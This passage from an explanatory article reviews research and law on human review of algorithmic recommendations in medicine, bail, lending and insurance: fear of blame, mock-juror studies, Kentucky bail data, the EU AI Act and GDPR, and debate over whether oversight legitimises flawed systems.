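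*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) works out the general case. Let a be the harm from needless caution, b the harm from missing a real problem, and d the extra blame for missing it after overriding the AI's warning. A reviewer who cares only about the patient overrides a warning if the chance of a problem is below a/(a + b). A reviewer who also fears blame overrides it only if the chance is below a/(a + b + d). In the example, the threshold falls from 9.1 to 3.2 percent. Fear of blame therefore prevents overrides when the chance of a problem is between those two figures, and more than 90 percent of those overrides would have been correct.

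McLaughlin and Spiess suggest changing the recommendations to reduce this effect. If reviewers are afraid to override warnings, the designer should issue fewer of them, and the AI should make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. The reviewer then has no recommendation to override and can use private information freely. This result is theoretical and depends on how much extra blame reviewers actually face.

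### Mock jurors and the missed bleed

Most malpractice claims settle out of court, so researchers have used mock jurors to estimate how juries would assign blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. One case involved a stroke patient with a brain bleed.

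The radiologist missed the bleed in every version of the case. Just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when the case description did not mention AI, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. A juror was therefore about 25 percentage points more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had gone against the AI's correct advice than when both had missed the bleed.

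Telling jurors about the AI's errors made them more lenient towards the radiologist. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient, compared with a third of those who were also told how often the AI's "clear" results are wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right unless they are told otherwise. A low error rate could also have suggested that this bleed was unusually hard to see.

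Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the radiologist's working method affects whether jurors side with the patient. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people acting as jurors read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI flag, after which the patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. The radiologist either read the scan once, after seeing the flag, or read it both before and after seeing the flag. With one reading, 74.7 percent of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 percent with two.

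The second figure is close to the 56 percent for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so reading twice may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. The experiment can't show whether jurors cared about the number of readings or about the radiologist forming a view before seeing the AI's output.

A method that impresses jurors may not protect patients. The radiologist in the story missed the bleed both times. In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, people who gave their own answer first were no better at catching a failing AI's errors. Double reading also takes time that a busy department may not have.

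In *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026), study co-author Grayson Baird says that radiologists have many incentives not to disagree with AI. As a result, patients undergo needless follow-up tests, and everyone who pays for healthcare shares the expense. Few of those patients will sue, because an unnecessary scan seldom does enough harm to justify a lawsuit.

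### Doctors who depart from usual care

A doctor who follows an unusual AI recommendation could face blame for ignoring accepted practice. Legal scholars worried that this risk would discourage doctors from using AI to tailor treatment to individual patients. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the idea on 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with Americans and extended it to Germany, where courts appoint medical experts whose opinions often settle a case. Their analysis covers 1,202 American laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians.

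Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed her. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups their average ratings by the dose the patient received.

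| What the doctor did | American laypeople | German physicians | German laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI recommended | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard dose, as the AI recommended | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Americans rated either dose 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it. Among German physicians, the AI's support made a clear difference only for the non-standard dose, which they rated about three quarters of a point higher. Among German laypeople, it made a clear difference only for the standard dose.

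All three groups gave the lowest rating to a doctor who departed from both the AI and standard care. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, doctors who accepted its advice and doctors who rejected it received similar ratings. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not deter doctors from following unusual AI advice. Their results also suggest that the law discourages doctors from giving unusual treatment for reasons only they know, since the AI will usually recommend standard care in those cases.

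The differences are all below one point, and the average participant found even the least popular decision fairly reasonable. The physicians came from four university hospitals and may judge AI differently from the experts German courts appoint. Like the studies of jurors, this one measured how people would judge a doctor after something has gone wrong, not whether fear of that judgment changes what doctors do.

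### Cover for lenient judges in Kentucky

Better evidence on behaviour comes from Kentucky, where a law gave judges recommendations based on risk levels that were already available to them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) analyses about 131,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. A court officer interviewed the defendant, calculated a risk score and phoned a judge, who decided within minutes. Before June 2011, the officer could choose whether to tell the judge if the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. From then on, the officer had to report the risk level, and the law recommended release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

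This recommendation followed directly from the risk level, so it should have changed little if recommendations matter only as information. Albright's alternative theory is that it changed the consequences of a mistake for the judge. Suppose a defendant has a 20 percent chance of misconduct if released, and the judge would suffer ten units of blame for it. The expected blame from release is then 2 units. If requiring bail is as bad for the judge as 1.5 units of blame, the judge will require it. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with the legislature. If the judge's share falls to six units, the expected blame from release is only 1.2 units, and the judge will release the defendant without having changed their mind about the risk.

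Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk cases. Part of the increase occurred because the law also required judges to consider risk levels, which they had previously ignored in about a fifth of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent among defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom judges could easily have recognised as low-risk without an algorithm.

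This fits the theory about blame but doesn't prove it. Judges may have followed the recommendation because it was the law, or because accepting it was slightly easier than giving a reason. In a summary for the Minneapolis Fed, Albright calls the results "consistent with algorithmic recommendations changing the cost of certain decisions". The estimates cover only how lenient judges were, so they don't show whether their decisions became more accurate.

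The choice of cut-off gave the state considerable influence. Judges had been lenient in only 32 percent of cases, but the state now recommended leniency in 90 percent. To match existing practice, it would have recommended leniency for scores below 4 instead of below 14, with no change to the algorithm's predictions. An agency that wants to know whether people follow its algorithm too readily therefore has to ask who chose the cut-off and whether overriding a recommendation exposes staff to blame.

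### Loan officers and visible mistakes

The evidence on blame in lending comes from interviews. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied German consumer loans of up to about one million euros through a roundtable with 13 experts and interviews with 19. The banks' software used fixed rules, although some staff called it AI. It showed a green light for approval, red for refusal and yellow when the answer was unclear. A risk analyst reviewed yellow applications and could decide largely independently of the software.

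The experts said that a bank influences overrides through pay and through how it treats mistakes, which Züger and colleagues call error culture. A reviewer whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts may be more cautious than one whose bonus depends on the amount lent, much as sales targets seemed to affect the officers in Zhejiang. Staff who fear serious consequences for a single bad loan may spend longer on each decision and be less willing to depart from the recommendation. Züger and colleagues did not measure how much these influences change decisions.

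One adviser described a couple who applied for a loan after the husband had accepted a severance payment. The payment easily covered the ten months until his pension started, but the software treated him as having no income. An adviser who overrides the red light in such a case takes a personal risk, because the file will show an ignored warning if the couple default. Nobody will find out that the couple would have repaid if the adviser accepts the refusal.

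Missing outcomes therefore affect blame as well as learning, and they give lenders and judges a reason to be strict even before the software makes a recommendation. That reason becomes stronger if the software recommends refusing or detaining someone, and weaker if it recommends approval or release.

The yellow light resembles the remedy McLaughlin and Spiess propose. An analyst who approves a yellow-light application has not defied the software, so a later default should attract less blame. A bank could check whether this works by comparing analysts' decisions on similar borderline applications with and without a recommendation.

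### What the EU's AI Act requires

European lawmakers have tried to ensure that reviewers can disagree with AI. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems, which include AI for credit assessment and many medical devices. Article 14 of the European Commission's consolidated text requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them for effective human oversight. It lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Earlier experiments suggest that several of these are difficult.

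| What Article 14 requires reviewers to be able to do | Evidence on how well people manage it |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect malfunctions | Only 6 of 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the heart-sound AI had become less reliable |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still scored 14 points lower when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors |
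| Interpret the output correctly | Loan specialists made better decisions with a simple cut-off than with the AI's exact estimate |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Nearly three quarters of mock jurors sided against a radiologist who had overridden a correct flag |
| Interrupt or stop the system | A reviewer first has to notice that something is wrong, as in the first row |

The second requirement assumes that people who know about automation bias can resist it. Awareness may help a little, but it cannot supply missing information, shorten a queue of cases or protect anyone from a lawsuit. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that the Act's drafting history doesn't explain why. They also argue that the Act divides responsibility badly, because it makes the provider responsible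 for enabling awareness even though the causes of the bias also lie in the workplace, which the provider doesn't control.

Article 26 in the European Commission's text places a separate duty on employers. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This comes closer to addressing caseload and blame, since a reviewer without time or backing from managers arguably lacks support. But the provision doesn't mention time, pay or blame, so a bank could give its officers full authority to override the software and still penalise every override that goes wrong.

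Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although exceptions are possible in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule works best if the two people make different mistakes, but they may make the same one if both start from the AI's suggested match.

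As of December 2026, none of these duties apply, because an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the rules for AI in areas such as credit assessment, education and law enforcement will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Banks therefore have another year to find out whether their officers can do what Article 14 requires, and makers of scan-reading software have about 20 months.

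### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then they can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

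This gives companies a reason to put a person between the software and the customer, and Züger and colleagues note that some have done so only as a formality. The EU's Court of Justice limited that tactic in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German agency that supplies credit scores to lenders. The court held that SCHUFA's automated score could itself be a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Züger and colleagues read the judgment more broadly, to mean that a process still counts as automated if a person merely accepts the software's recommendation.

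On that reading, a reviewer must be able to assess the application and reach a different answer. The rule also depends on whether courts and regulators can tell genuine review from a rubber stamp, which is hard to do from the override rate. Better evidence would be which documents officers opened, what reasons they gave and how often they caught errors planted in test applications.

In a later judgment, C-203/22, the court held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in an automated decision, so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. People need this explanation to contest a decision, but more detail may not help them. In the FCA's credit experiment, consumers who saw the exact decision rule were worse at recognising refusals based on flawed logic.

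American health insurance rules focus on refusals. Before a private plan in the federal Medicare programme issues a refusal on medical grounds, a physician or another suitable health professional must review it. A California law in force since January 2025 lets insurers use AI in these reviews, but only a licensed clinician may refuse, delay or change treatment on grounds of medical necessity.

Reserving human review for refusals makes sense if wrongly refusing treatment does more harm than wrongly paying for it. It also saves clinicians' time, because software can approve straightforward requests. But the rules work only if the clinician examines the individual patient's case and is willing to disagree with the software. The clinician often works for the insurer, which saves money when it refuses, and a review lasting a second or two is too short to examine a case. An enforcement agency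 would need to check how clinicians reach their decisions, not just whether one of them signed the refusal.

### Does human oversight legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green, who ran the experiments on risk scores with Chen, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In 2022, after surveying 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, Green argued that the policies rely on people to correct errors and biases that people mostly can't correct. The promise of oversight then makes a flawed system seem acceptable, so an agency can adopt a tool it might otherwise have had to reject. When the tool causes harm, blame falls on the caseworker who approved the decision instead of the managers who bought the tool or the company that built it.

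Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this evidence and decide whether to allow the algorithm.

The first part of Green's argument is too sweeping if it means oversight never works. Call screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow miscalculated scores, and loan evaluators with rich information and explanations corrected some of an accurate algorithm's mistakes. These successes depended on what the reviewers knew and how the organisation arranged their work. This strengthens the case for Green's remedy, because an agency can't assume that another office's results will hold in its own.

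Defenders of human review reply that correcting errors is only one of its purposes. Züger and colleagues draw on work by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who identify nine roles a person can have in an automated process. These include accepting responsibility, giving reasons for a decision and protecting the dignity of the people it affects. A mother whose child may go into foster care can reasonably want someone to read her file, listen to her and answer for the decision, even if software would be just as accurate.

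Züger and colleagues argue that people should be liable only if they have the means to influence the outcome. Some critics call a person who lacks those means a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A caseworker with two minutes per case and no access to the reasons for a score could take the blame for an error they had no realistic chance to prevent.

Appeals may also serve the other purposes, especially contestability, more easily than having someone approve every recommendation. A person who appeals often brings facts that the software lacked, such as the roadworks outside the bakery, and the reviewer has fewer cases to examine. But appeals help only people who realise that something is wrong and have time to object, and many consumers in the FCA's experiment did not realise that anything was wrong. An agency that relied on appeals would still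 need random audits to find mistakes that nobody contests.

### What a banker's involvement adds

Human review can make people more willing to follow advice even when it doesn't improve the advice. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested this at a large German savings bank. They trained an AI to predict whether borrowers would default on personal loans, and it was right 73 percent of the time on loans it had not seen before. Twenty-seven bankers each advised on ten loans, before and after seeing the AI's estimate of the risk, and their final advice counted.

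The bankers had the same seven facts about each loan as the AI. Their final investment recommendations differed from the AI's in 30 percent of cases and were 3 percentage points less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. The study had too few bankers and loans to rule out a modest gain or loss in quality.

Yang and colleagues next offered ten of the loans as investments to customers visiting two branches, and analysed the decisions of 130 of them. Customers had 100 euros to invest in each loan and decided once before and once after receiving advice. They knew that at least one in ten customers would receive the real outcome of one decision. Some got the AI's advice. Others got the most common advice among the bankers who had worked with the AI, but believed it came from a single banker. Both sets of recommendations were right for seven of the ten loans.

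On the four loans where the banker and the AI alone gave identical advice, customers followed the advice 79 percent of the time if a banker had been involved and 68 percent if it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjustment for differences in the advice, a banker's involvement made customers 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow it. The effect was clearest for riskier loans.

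A third group received the bankers' advice without learning that the bankers had used AI, and followed it about as often, so customers were probably responding to the banker's presence rather than to the idea that a banker and an AI would do better together. Yang and colleagues conclude from a further online experiment that the banker mainly made people feel more comfortable relying on the advice.

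Yang and colleagues estimate that customers' payoffs were 44.9 percent higher with the banker's involvement. They calculated this from the logarithm of each payoff, which gives great weight to investments that lost nearly everything, so the increase in average earnings was probably smaller.

Whether such an effect is good depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose a banker's involvement leads customers to follow the advice in 155 more decisions out of 1,000. Customers can only invest or not invest, so each of these decisions either improves or gets worse. If the advice is right in 70 percent of them, about 108 improve and 47 get worse. If it is right in only 40 percent, 62 improve and 93 get worse.

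Customers could not see how carefully the bankers had worked, so a bank whose staff approved every recommendation unread might gain just as much trust. Its customers would then lose some of the scepticism that could have protected them from a bad model. Yang and colleagues warn against applying their result where the AI is unreliable. This risk of false reassurance is close to Green's worry about legitimacy, although the experiment concerned investment advice, not government decisions. Patients might also trust an AI's diagnosis more when told that a doctor has checked it, so a hospital should measure how many errors its doctors catch before it offers that reassurance.
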